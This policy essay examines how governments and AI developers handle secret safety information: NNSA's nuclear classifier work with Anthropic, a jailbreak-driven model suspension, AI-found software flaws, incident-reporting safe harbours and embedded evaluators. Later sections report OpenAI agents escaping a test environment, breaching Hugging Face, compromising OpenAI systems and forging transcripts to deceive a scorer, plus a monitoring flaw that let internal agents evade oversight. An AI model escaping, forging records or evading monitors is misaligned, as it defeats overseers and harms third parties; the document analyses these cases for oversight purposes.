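Governments hold some dangerous information that they can't share even with a trusted applicant. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, knows which questions a bomb-maker would need answered. A developer that wants its chatbot to refuse those questions doesn't know what they are, and most of its employees lack the security clearance to be told.

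Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff began trying to draw nuclear secrets out of Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. After a year of testing, the agency wrote a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says that NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff read it. The staff used it to build a classifier, a small AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign.

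They then had to test the classifier without either side breaking its own rules. NNSA could not reveal the secrets behind its list, and Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 artificial ones, ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. NNSA confirmed whether each label was right but didn't have to explain why, so Anthropic could correct the classifier without learning the physics.

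In a test of 300 prompts, the classifier caught 94.8% of those about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of the whole set correctly. All the errors were misses, so 3.8% of the whole set must equal 5.2% of the weapons prompts. Weapons prompts therefore made up about 73% of the set (3.8 ÷ 5.2), leaving only about 80 harmless ones. When there are no false alarms in *n* harmless prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level, which is nearly 4% for 80 prompts. The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When news from the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some of those conversations. A second system, which summarises flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

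The subject of a test can still reveal a secret. Suppose the security agency in the opening example sends the company 50 test prompts and marks 40 as dangerous. If all 40 concern the same industrial controller, the engineer will guess that something is wrong with it. The agency can hide its interest in the controller by also marking prompts about other equipment as dangerous, but the company may then spend time guarding against dangers that don't exist. Users can also learn from the finished filter by rewording a question until the model stops refusing, so very precise indicators could reveal what they were meant to protect.

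Outsiders have to take most of this on trust. Anthropic published the results, but nobody without a clearance can check whether the list covers the right dangers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to relying on faith in institutions where verifiable evidence is needed.

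The arrangement also depends on the two sides staying on good terms. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after a public dispute over AI safeguards (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Anthropic could presumably have kept using the classifier, since it runs on the company's own systems. But a filter needs updating as models and users change, and without NNSA nobody could tell Anthropic whether its new labels were right. Anthropic had said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum. If other developers set up similar work with NNSA, a dispute between the government and one company would do less damage.

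Testing of this kind also has to keep up with the models. Anthropic's first nuclear tests began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved to a newer model within seven months. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud service with Amazon for secret and restricted nuclear data, the first the agency had approved for such material. NNSA's head, Brandon Williams, said at the time that the government could no longer work on a procurement cycle of five to seven years, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*.

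### The clearance problem

NNSA wrote its list so that Anthropic could use it. But an agency can also tell a developer that its model is dangerous without saying why, and then the people who could fix the model don't know what to fix.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic found a report that it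 believed was the basis of the order, but it did not know for certain.

Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company, the government and Amazon then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence together. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. It still trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. This is mostly Anthropic's account, and officials may have had concerns that they haven't made public. No one has said that the Amazon report was classified, but Anthropic still couldn't begin the repair until it knew what the complaint was.

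Secrecy could cause the same delay more often under that month's executive order. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), requires a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking, with results to be shared with developers "as appropriate". Withholding the test questions themselves is sensible, because a developer that has seen them can train its model to pass, and the score is then little guide to the model's other behaviour. But a developer that hears only that its model has failed must guess at a cause, make a change and submit the model again. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that classification would let the government widen or narrow its review without telling the public. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the NSA's deputy director has not said which companies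 are taking part.

Giving security clearances to a few employees at each developer would help, but foreign nationals, who do much of the research at American AI companies, would usually be ineligible. A cleared employee might also learn exactly what was wrong and then be forbidden to explain it to the colleagues who had to fix it. It would be better for the agency to write two versions at the same time, a secret one and one that the developer can use, as NNSA did. The usable version might contain only a description of the unwanted behaviour and a few examples that aren't in the secret test. An agency that restricts a model on secret grounds should have to supply this version within a day or so, since the restriction already reveals publicly that something is wrong.

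### Software flaws and the 90-day rule

Software engineers have the most experience of keeping dangerous findings secret for a limited time. According to Anthropic, in coordinated disclosure the finder of a flaw usually publishes it 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one is released sooner. The deadline puts pressure on a software maintainer who would rather ignore the private report, and the 45 days after a patch give users time to install it.

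In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview put this convention under great strain. Anthropic kept the model from general release because of its hacking ability, and used it and other Claude models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Human experts can't check flaws nearly as fast as the models find them. The table shows how the numbers fall at each later stage.

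| Stage, at 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after that review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore fixed about 12% of the 5,087 flaws reported to them. Some of the rest were recent reports, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without publishing an advisory, but they were already falling behind in the spring. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 most serious flaws they had been told about, and that some asked Anthropic to slow down. Unchecked reports add to their work. If about 6% of these were false,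 the same share as among the reviewed findings, maintainers would have spent time on some 190 flaws that didn't exist.

Slowing disclosure protects the volunteers but leaves Anthropic holding more undisclosed flaws for longer. Even if only half of the possible flaws are real, a thief who copied the full list would have about 19,000 weaknesses to choose from. The company has since said it will shift its support from finding flaws towards disclosing them, fixing them and deploying the patches. This makes sense, because finding more flaws does little good while maintainers still have a backlog to fix.

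Anthropic's dashboard can also record a flaw without revealing what it is. For each finding in its ledger, the company publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full details. Nobody can practically work out the flaw from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. The ledger shows only the hash and a date until Anthropic reports the flaw to the maintainer. It then adds the severity and the date of discovery, and when the disclosure period closes, it adds the name of the project and the type of flaw. Anthropic keeps withdrawn entries in the ledger and labels them as withdrawn.

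An AI company could record its own safety incidents in the same way, so that it could not later change the record of what it knew. But Anthropic takes the dates in its ledger from its own records, and a date can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so outsiders cannot rely on it to show when the company knew something. The ledger also doesn't show findings that were never added to it. In November it had 7,349 entries, less than a fifth of the number of possible flaws.

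In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of software flaws, checks them and decides which to fix first. Companies take part voluntarily, and K&L Gates (2026) warned that the main legal protections for those that share information were authorised only until 30 September. Gold Eagle could stop several companies from searching the same code, but it can't write patches for overworked volunteer maintainers. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards on disclosing and handling flaws, argues that the bottleneck is dealing with bugs rather than finding them, and the figures for Mythos Preview support her view.

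### When the government wants to use the flaw

The NSA, one of the agencies behind the Gold Eagle clearinghouse (Steptoe, 2026), also breaks into foreign computers. It may want to use a flaw that Gold Eagle would want patched. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* reports that the clearinghouse's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. It would help to promise publicly that no agency will delay the repair of a reported flaw in order to exploit it.

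The United States has had a public procedure since November 2017 for handling software flaws that the government finds or buys. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), officials from several agencies weigh the danger to everyone who uses the software against the flaw's value for spying, policing or military operations. They then either tell the maker or keep the flaw secret, and every year they reconsider each flaw they have kept secret.

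The public sees very little of the result. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, reports that 39 flaws were disclosed in fiscal 2023. Ten of them came from reconsiderations of earlier cases, so the yearly review does change some decisions. But the number of flaws that agencies submitted for review stays classified, and Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out that agencies can keep some flaws out of the process altogether. The public therefore can't tell whether the 39 were most of the flaws agencies held or a small fraction. The law, as PolicyRisk summarises it, also requires the appendix to give the number of flaws known to have been patched, but ODNI reported that number as unknown.

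Keeping a software flaw secret can lead to serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole EternalBlue, the tool that exploited it. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017, and the thieves published the tool in April. In May, attackers used it in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted hospitals across Britain's National Health Service.

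Secrecy also loses its value when someone else finds the same flaw. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of finding it each month. The chance is about 6% over three months (1 − 0.98³) and about 38% over two years (1 − 0.98²⁴). If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the chance over three months is about 49%. These percentages are invented, but such an increase is plausible. An official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure US government systems within hours (NDTV, *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities In Classified US Government Systems*). Once other countries have models as good, a yearly review will be too slow for many of the flaws the government keeps secret.

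### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | Who holds the material | Who rules on access | What is recorded | When restriction ends | If the holder fails or refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers | Authors and journals | Authors and journals, advised by the board | The board's advice and votes | On publication | No other body was ready to take over |
| IBBIS | IBBIS | A committee of experts | Who applied, from where and why | When the material is judged safe to release | A successor takes over |
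| NNSA and Anthropic | NNSA has the secrets; Anthropic has the conversations | Each side, for its own material | Summary results, published by Anthropic | No public date | The filter can keep running, without expert checks |
| Coordinated disclosure | The finder, then also the maintainer | The finder | In Anthropic's case, a public ledger of hashes | After 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch | The finder can publish if the maintainer does nothing |
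| VEP | The agency with the flaw | Officials from several agencies | Classified counts for Congress; a public total of disclosures | When officials choose to disclose it | A thief or rival may use the flaw first |

Only coordinated disclosure sets a date on which secrecy normally ends, unless someone makes a case for extending it. Under IBBIS, NNSA and the VEP, secrecy continues until the holder decides otherwise, and a cautious or busy holder may never make that decision. A fixed 90-day limit would be reckless for nuclear weapons designs, because no patch can make them harmless. But the test results, datasets and filters built around such secrets could have a set review date, with someone other than the holder taking part in the review.

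### The evidence for openness and for restriction

The first argument for openness is that it lets other people check claims. Scientists can't replicate a result if they can't see the data, and a mistaken claim of danger may last longer when few people can examine it. The suspension of Fable 5 is a small example, if Anthropic's account is right. The company says that once it could study the evidence and run the same test on other models, it found that the supposedly special danger was ordinary. Openness also brings in more defenders. During the suspension, more than 100 security experts and executives told the government that Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In their view, the restriction took tools away from defenders without stopping their adversaries. Many of them said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones,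 for security audits, so they had some basis for the comparison.

The evidence for restricting information is strongest when a repair is possible and under way. Wittmann and colleagues were able to tell the suppliers about the weakness and update the screening software before making it public. If Anthropic had published everything it had reported to maintainers by November, attackers would have had details of more than 4,400 flaws with no known patch. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft released its patch and still infected many computers that hadn't installed it, which suggests that details should stay secret for a little while after the first repair.

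Neither side has a controlled comparison. No one has publicly traced an attack to the H5N1 papers since 2012, but such attacks are so rare that fourteen years without a known one is weak evidence that publishing them was safe. No one can count the discoveries scientists missed because they could not get restricted data, either.

A custodian can still do better by judging each case than by following a general preference for openness or secrecy. Anthropic is drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, based on how much a technique adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone else could find it. Ease of discovery matters most for deciding how long to keep a technique secret. If weaker models can already do the same thing, as with the Amazon report, secrecy protects almost nobody. If a technique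 is hard to find and a fix is weeks away, keeping it secret until then could prevent a lot of harm.

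## What a report may be used for, and who else may see it

A regulator that receives an incident report can use it to prevent the next incident or to punish the company that sent it. Lawyers for anyone who was hurt will want the report too, and companies know this when they decide what to write down. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites research suggesting that some firms deliberately keep fewer records of security breaches in case the records are used in a lawsuit. It also cites a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if courts could not force the report's disclosure. The physicians were only predicting their own behaviour, but their answers are consistent with the research on firms.

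Protection can also go too far. Manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public. There is also some evidence that reporting to an enforcer makes people safer. One study that Wei and Heim describe found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average where companies had to report data breaches to a state attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data from reporting, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had taken the decryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

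### When reporting pays

Suppose that reporting an incident will cost a company L in penalties, lawsuits and lost business. If the company stays silent, there is a probability d that someone finds out anyway, and it then pays L plus a fine F for hiding the incident. A company that cared only about money would report when

L < d × (L + F)

which rearranges to

L < d × F / (1 − d).

California's maximum fine for failing to report is $1 million. If a hidden incident has a one in ten chance of coming out, this company would report only when reporting cost it less than about $111,000, and a single serious lawsuit could cost far more. The FRONTIER Act's fines of up to $1 million a day would raise that threshold to $10 million for an incident hidden for 90 days. If better detection raised the chance of discovery to one in two, the threshold under California's existing fine would be $1 million.

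A safe harbour reduces L instead. Companies also care about their reputation and their staff's opinion of them, so many will report even when reporting isn't worthwhile under the formula. But the formula shows that a safe harbour has to lower the cost of reporting without lowering the cost of causing harm. If reporting removed every cost of an incident, a company would have little financial reason to prevent the next one.

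### Four American protections

American law has tried this in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity.

| Protection | What it covers | What it prevents | What it leaves out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident-board bar, in section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code | Reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents | Use of any part of a board report in a suit for damages over the accident | Investigators' factual reports, physical evidence, witnesses | Permanent law |
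| Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) | Reports that pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers send to NASA | Use of the report in enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator; fines and licence suspensions for some unintended violations | Accidents and crimes | Standing regulation and FAA policy |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Analyses that hospitals and doctors prepare for registered patient-safety organisations | Subpoenas, public-records requests and use in most legal proceedings | Medical records and other original documents; some evidence of crimes | Permanent law |
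| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical signs of cyberattacks, and defences against them | Lawsuits over the sharing itself; public-records requests; use by regulators against the sharer's lawful activities | Personal information unrelated to the threat, which the sharer must remove; some criminal investigations | Lapsed on 1 October 2025; revived that November until 30 January 2026; later extended to 30 September 2026 |

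The accident-board bar and the patient-safety law protect a document but leave the underlying facts available. A family suing an airline cannot show the jury the NTSB's conclusion about the cause of a crash, but it can use the investigators' factual report and hire its own experts. A hospital can withhold its analysis of a botched operation, but not the patient's chart. The same approach would have helped the regulator in the opening example, who could not use the engineer's log because the company had handed it over on a promise of no penalty. The engineer wrote the log before anyone thought of reporting, so a better promise would have covered the company's explanation of the log and left the log itself open to an ordinary legal demand.

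Some documents are both required by law and shared voluntarily. Hospitals argued that incident records they sent to a patient-safety organisation were privileged even if state law required them to keep the records. Florida's Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). An AI safe harbour would need a similar limit. Otherwise, a developer could protect a compulsory report by sending a copy to a voluntary exchange such as the Frontier Model Forum's.

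ASRS grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, then asked NASA to run it because pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes the reporter's name before anyone else sees the report, except that it passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the name attached.

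The penalty waiver applies only if the pilot sent the report within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately or through incompetence, and had no other violation in the previous five years. Even then, the FAA can record the violation if it learns of it from another source. According to Wei and Heim, ASRS has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had picked up. Nobody can say how many accidents it has prevented, because there is no comparable aviation system without it.

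Lawmakers should be careful about copying the ASRS waiver for AI companies, because a pilot who reports a mistake is an individual who will be on board if it happens again, while a frontier developer is a large company and the people its models harm are often strangers to it. The waiver's conditions are still a sensible starting point. A developer could avoid a fine if it reported promptly, had not acted deliberately, had hurt nobody and had no recent record of similar failures. Australia is considering a protection of this kind for companies that report on time.

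The 2015 cybersecurity law would already cover some AI incidents. The stolen credentials and server name that let OpenAI and Hugging Face connect their evidence are the kind of technical information it protects. The law is much less likely to cover a model that deceives its developer without touching anyone's computer. Any protection after 30 September 2026 also depends on another renewal by Congress, and companies will be slow to build a permanent exchange on legal protection that lasts a few months at a time.

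### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim looked for wider patterns by comparing American reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the research on these industries and on AI governance, identified seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ, and classified selected systems on each. The table applies their dimensions to ASRS and California's SB 53.

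| Dimension | Options | ASRS | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Sender and receiver | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Aviation workers to NASA | Developers and the public to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss or harm | Everything short of an accident | Mostly harm |
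| Enforcement | Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary | Compulsory for developers |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, with names then removed | Confidential |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Safety alerts and a public database without names | Limited sharing, a yearly summary and possible fines |

Few systems achieve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually require opposite choices. Wei and Heim suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

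The value of anonymity depends on who is reporting. Individuals fear reprisals, even in systems where nobody else knows who they are. Staff can also become reluctant to report internally if their employer must later send the government a report that names them. Companies that file compulsory reports usually identify themselves, and a regulator needs to know who they are to ask them questions. For AI, this suggests that the report should name the developer but not the engineer who noticed the problem.

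Near misses are valuable mainly because they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. Researchers broadly agree that regulators should not punish people for reporting their own near misses. I would make an exception for deliberate violations, as ASRS does, since a reckless act may be harmless only by luck.

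Compulsory reports usually go to regulators, while agencies that cannot punish anyone tend to run the voluntary systems. That separation helps win trust. It also avoids a conflict of interest, because a regulator may not want to collect evidence of incidents that make it look ineffective. But a neutral recipient isn't enough. NASA also runs a reporting system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

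Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete over technical secrets, harm from their models crosses many industries, and their employees have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other programmes. There are also so few frontier developers that one developer's refusal to take part would leave a large gap. The study can only suggest designs, because it covers only selected American systems and does not weigh costs against benefits.

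Its findings still favour two reporting channels for AI. Developers would have to report serious incidents to a regulator, and could report near misses in confidence to a body that cannot fine them. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive the near-miss reports, because it already tests models and has no power to punish.

### What the state AI laws keep secret

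California, New York and Illinois all exempt reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests, along with the regular summaries in which large developers assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) explains that publishing this information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. The rules on sharing it with other officials differ, as the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's enacted text show.

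| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also exempt from public-records requests | Reports from employees | – | Reports from employees, unredacted audits, auditors' working papers |
| Who may receive incident reports | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies | Other governmental entities | Legislature, governor, federal government, appropriate state agencies |
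| Who may receive internal-use summaries | Nobody named | Other governmental entities | Nobody named |
| Staff who may see internal-use reports | Those with a specific need to know | Those authorised to know | Those with a specific need to know |
| Trade secrets and security when sharing | Officials must strongly consider the risks | Officials may consider the risks | Officials must strongly consider the risks |
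| First anonymised summary due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The states require these reports and keep them confidential, but this protects a developer less than the aviation and medical laws do. None of the three reporting sections stops a court from admitting a report as evidence or an official from using it to seek a fine. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every incident report and is also the only official who can sue for penalties, of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A truthful report could show that the developer broke its own safety framework, which is itself punishable.

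A report's confidentiality is also less secure once a state shares it with a federal agency. The state can exempt the report from its own public-records law, but federal law governs requests for the agency's copy. The federal exemption for confidential business information may well apply, but a state official cannot promise a developer that it will.

### Are useful reports locked in a state agency?

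The legal texts allow officials in all three states to send incident reports to the federal government. Arnold and Llerena object that some states restrict the sharing of what they learn about internal use, and that such information is much less useful "locked away in a state agency in Illinois", but their objection doesn't apply to incident reports.

The objection is stronger for internal-use summaries. The California and Illinois legislatures listed what officials may send to other bodies and left these summaries out. A cautious state lawyer would probably treat that omission as deliberate, although neither state expressly forbids officials to pass the summaries on, and someone could argue that a federal analyst has a "specific need to know". New York put both kinds of document on its list.

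This gap matters because a quarterly summary may be the only place a government learns of a danger that isn't a critical safety incident, such as a model that keeps returning to one industrial controller. In New York, the office could send that summary the same day to the federal analysts who know about the controller's flaw. California and Illinois could close the gap by adding internal-use summaries to their lists.

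Even in New York, though, a report may never be shared, because all three laws let officials share reports but none requires it or sets a deadline. New York's office must at least consider sending reports to the attorney general. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) also lets the office write further rules, including rules about information after an incident and sharing plans.

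People outside government have the least access. No state names other developers, possible victims or independent researchers as recipients. An official could perhaps warn a water company of a danger without handing over the report, but the reporting sections do not clearly authorise this. The yearly summaries won't help much either. An incident that a developer reports to Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary for two years. With so few frontier developers, an anonymised account detailed enough to be useful may also identify the company.

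Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to warn vulnerable companies and, where appropriate, the public. *AI Security Priorities* found similar demand among more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. It ranks trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, although some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services.

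### Why developers want confidentiality

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out the companies' concerns in detail. It covers routine disclosure, but most of the concerns also apply to incident reports. If a company reveals how much computing power it devotes to internal work, competitors can infer its research strategy, and may learn of a new model long before its release. They may also speed up their own efforts to automate AI research. Details of safeguards could help attackers, or even a misaligned model, evade them. A company that admits to letting its models work with little supervision may attract bad publicity or regulators' attention.

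Most of these are reasons to limit who sees the information, not to keep it from everyone. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties, under confidentiality agreements where necessary. Some details could become public after a short delay. For example, a company might tell a regulator immediately that an internal model is a variant of one already on sale, and tell everyone else when the variant is released.

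Protecting a company's reputation is a much weaker reason for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues accept that no summary can remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it learns, but regulators need this information so that they can object. Outside scrutiny can also help the company. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic needed to know about them, but publishing instructions for exploiting them would have helped only attackers.

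### Splitting one report

The Hugging Face breach shows how a developer could give different readers different parts of one report. Hugging Face should hear first and receive everything it needs to remove the intruder, including the server names and the list of stolen credentials. The table suggests what others could receive. It combines Charnock and colleagues' distinction between summaries and sensitive details with the recipients and questions that Arnold and Llerena propose.

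| Part of the report | Public | Regulator | Other developers | Security agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened, when and to whom | Yes, once the victim has secured its systems | Yes, in the first notice | Yes | Yes |
| The unknown software flaw | After a patch | That it exists, and progress on the repair | Immediate protective steps if they use the software | Technical details, for defence |
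| How the agents escaped the test environment | General description | Full account | The design weakness, without details of OpenAI's network | Methods that might work elsewhere |
| Prompts, incentives and disabled safeguards | Summary | Full account | Enough to check their own tests | Details relevant to an attack |
| Records of the agents' actions and messages | Selected extracts | Full access, on the developer's premises if necessary | Patterns to look for | Extracts showing new attack methods |
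| Why monitoring failed | Summary, after repairs | Full account | The type of failure | Only if it affects government systems |
| Model design and computing power | No | What it needs to judge the danger | No | Only what a specific threat requires |
| Plans to restart the tests | Main safeguards | Full plan, before the restart | Lessons for similar tests | Any remaining threat to other systems |

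Each reader would also need limits on how it uses the information. Other developers could use it to make their models safer but not to copy OpenAI's methods. Security agencies could use it to defend computer systems and warn their owners. The agencies should not learn of the unknown flaw before the people who can repair it, because an agency might prefer to exploit it.

The regulator needs the most freedom to use the report. It should be able to halt the tests based on an unconfirmed first notice, because waiting for proof could expose another company to the same attack. If OpenAI reported promptly and honestly, a safe harbour could stop the regulator from using the explanation OpenAI wrote for the report to justify a fine. The regulator could still obtain the original logs and Hugging Face's own evidence through a legal demand, and Hugging Face could use both in a claim for damages.

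OpenAI would probably prepare the different versions, since it knows the material best, but it should not make the final decision on what to remove. California and Illinois already require developers to justify redactions in the safety documents they publish, as far as secrecy allows, and to keep the unredacted information for five years. If that rule also applied to incident reports, the regulator could compare the public version with the original and order the company to restore anything it removed just to avoid embarrassment.

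## How evaluators, employees and other companies can raise a warning

A developer can give different readers different parts of an incident report only if it has noticed the incident and chosen to report it. Otherwise, someone else has to raise the warning. An evaluator working in the company's offices may find the problem, or an employee may already know about it. Researchers sometimes find traces of it on the open web, and another developer may see its own model do the same thing. Contracts and laws restrict whom each of them may tell.

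### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models over the internet before release, which tells them little about how a company supervises the models it uses internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) proposes that evaluators work in the developer's offices, with the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. In a pilot of this approach at Anthropic in March 2026, a METR employee found that changing one setting made Anthropic's software mislabel the traffic from its internal agents, which then largely escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

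An evaluator who finds something like this has to report it to someone. Charnock and colleagues list four possible arrangements, each with a drawback.

| Who receives the warning | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular, because there is no formal procedure | Nothing to negotiate | The evaluator has to improvise, perhaps with the manager whose work it is criticising |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | Can order a repair the same day | Has the company's deadlines and reputation to think about |
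| An independent oversight body, such as the board | Can overrule managers | May meet rarely and lack technical staff |
| A government body | Can protect people outside the company | Companies may admit fewer evaluators or show them less |

Charnock and colleagues propose that concerns go first to the senior employee, and that serious or unresolved ones go to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The most serious concerns would go to a government only if the company's own governance had failed to deal with them, and only once embedded assessments had matured.

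That order works for a weakness in monitoring, which the developer can repair before anyone gets hurt. It works badly if the evaluator discovers that a model has already broken into a hospital's server, because the hospital would not be warned until the concern had moved up through the developer. For such cases, the contract could allow the evaluator to warn the server's owner if the developer has not done so within 24 hours. The owner needs to know only which server the model entered and when, which reveals nothing about how the model works.

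The paper also suggests that an exit clause could let a developer withdraw from an assessment before the evaluators publish their findings. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company keep the worst findings unpublished. If a contract has such a clause, withdrawing should not cancel the evaluators' right to warn someone in danger.

### METR's terms at OpenAI

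METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much the terms of access matter. OpenAI invited the investigators for two days at the end of July, then twice more in August to address remaining questions. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, reports that they could study the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices and stayed until ten at night. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said they learned some of the most important things, such as how the agents organised themselves, only on their last day there. METR estimates that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

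The investigators could read the agents' messages and unedited reasoning, but Charnock and colleagues note that they could not question the model involved or directly examine data from OpenAI's infrastructure. METR also lists what OpenAI excluded from the investigation: earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal inquiry and its planned repairs. Buck Shlegeris is the chief executive of Redwood Research, whose chief scientist took part in the investigation. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's systems probably matters more than the Hugging Face attack for judging how serious the incident was.

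METR's private report contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the published version to 30, so METR paraphrased others. METR could tell readers whether the redactions affected its conclusions, which makes the published version easier to trust. METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000.

Even on these terms, the investigators found that the agents had researched how to forge their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful forgeries. This is much better evidence of deception than the unapproved message board, so it strengthens the argument that California's law required a report from OpenAI.

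The findings still warrant some caution. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had AI models read most of them, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, described those models as "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

### What the September pledges have produced

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give them "employee-like access." By the end of November the two companies had made quite different arrangements.

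Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

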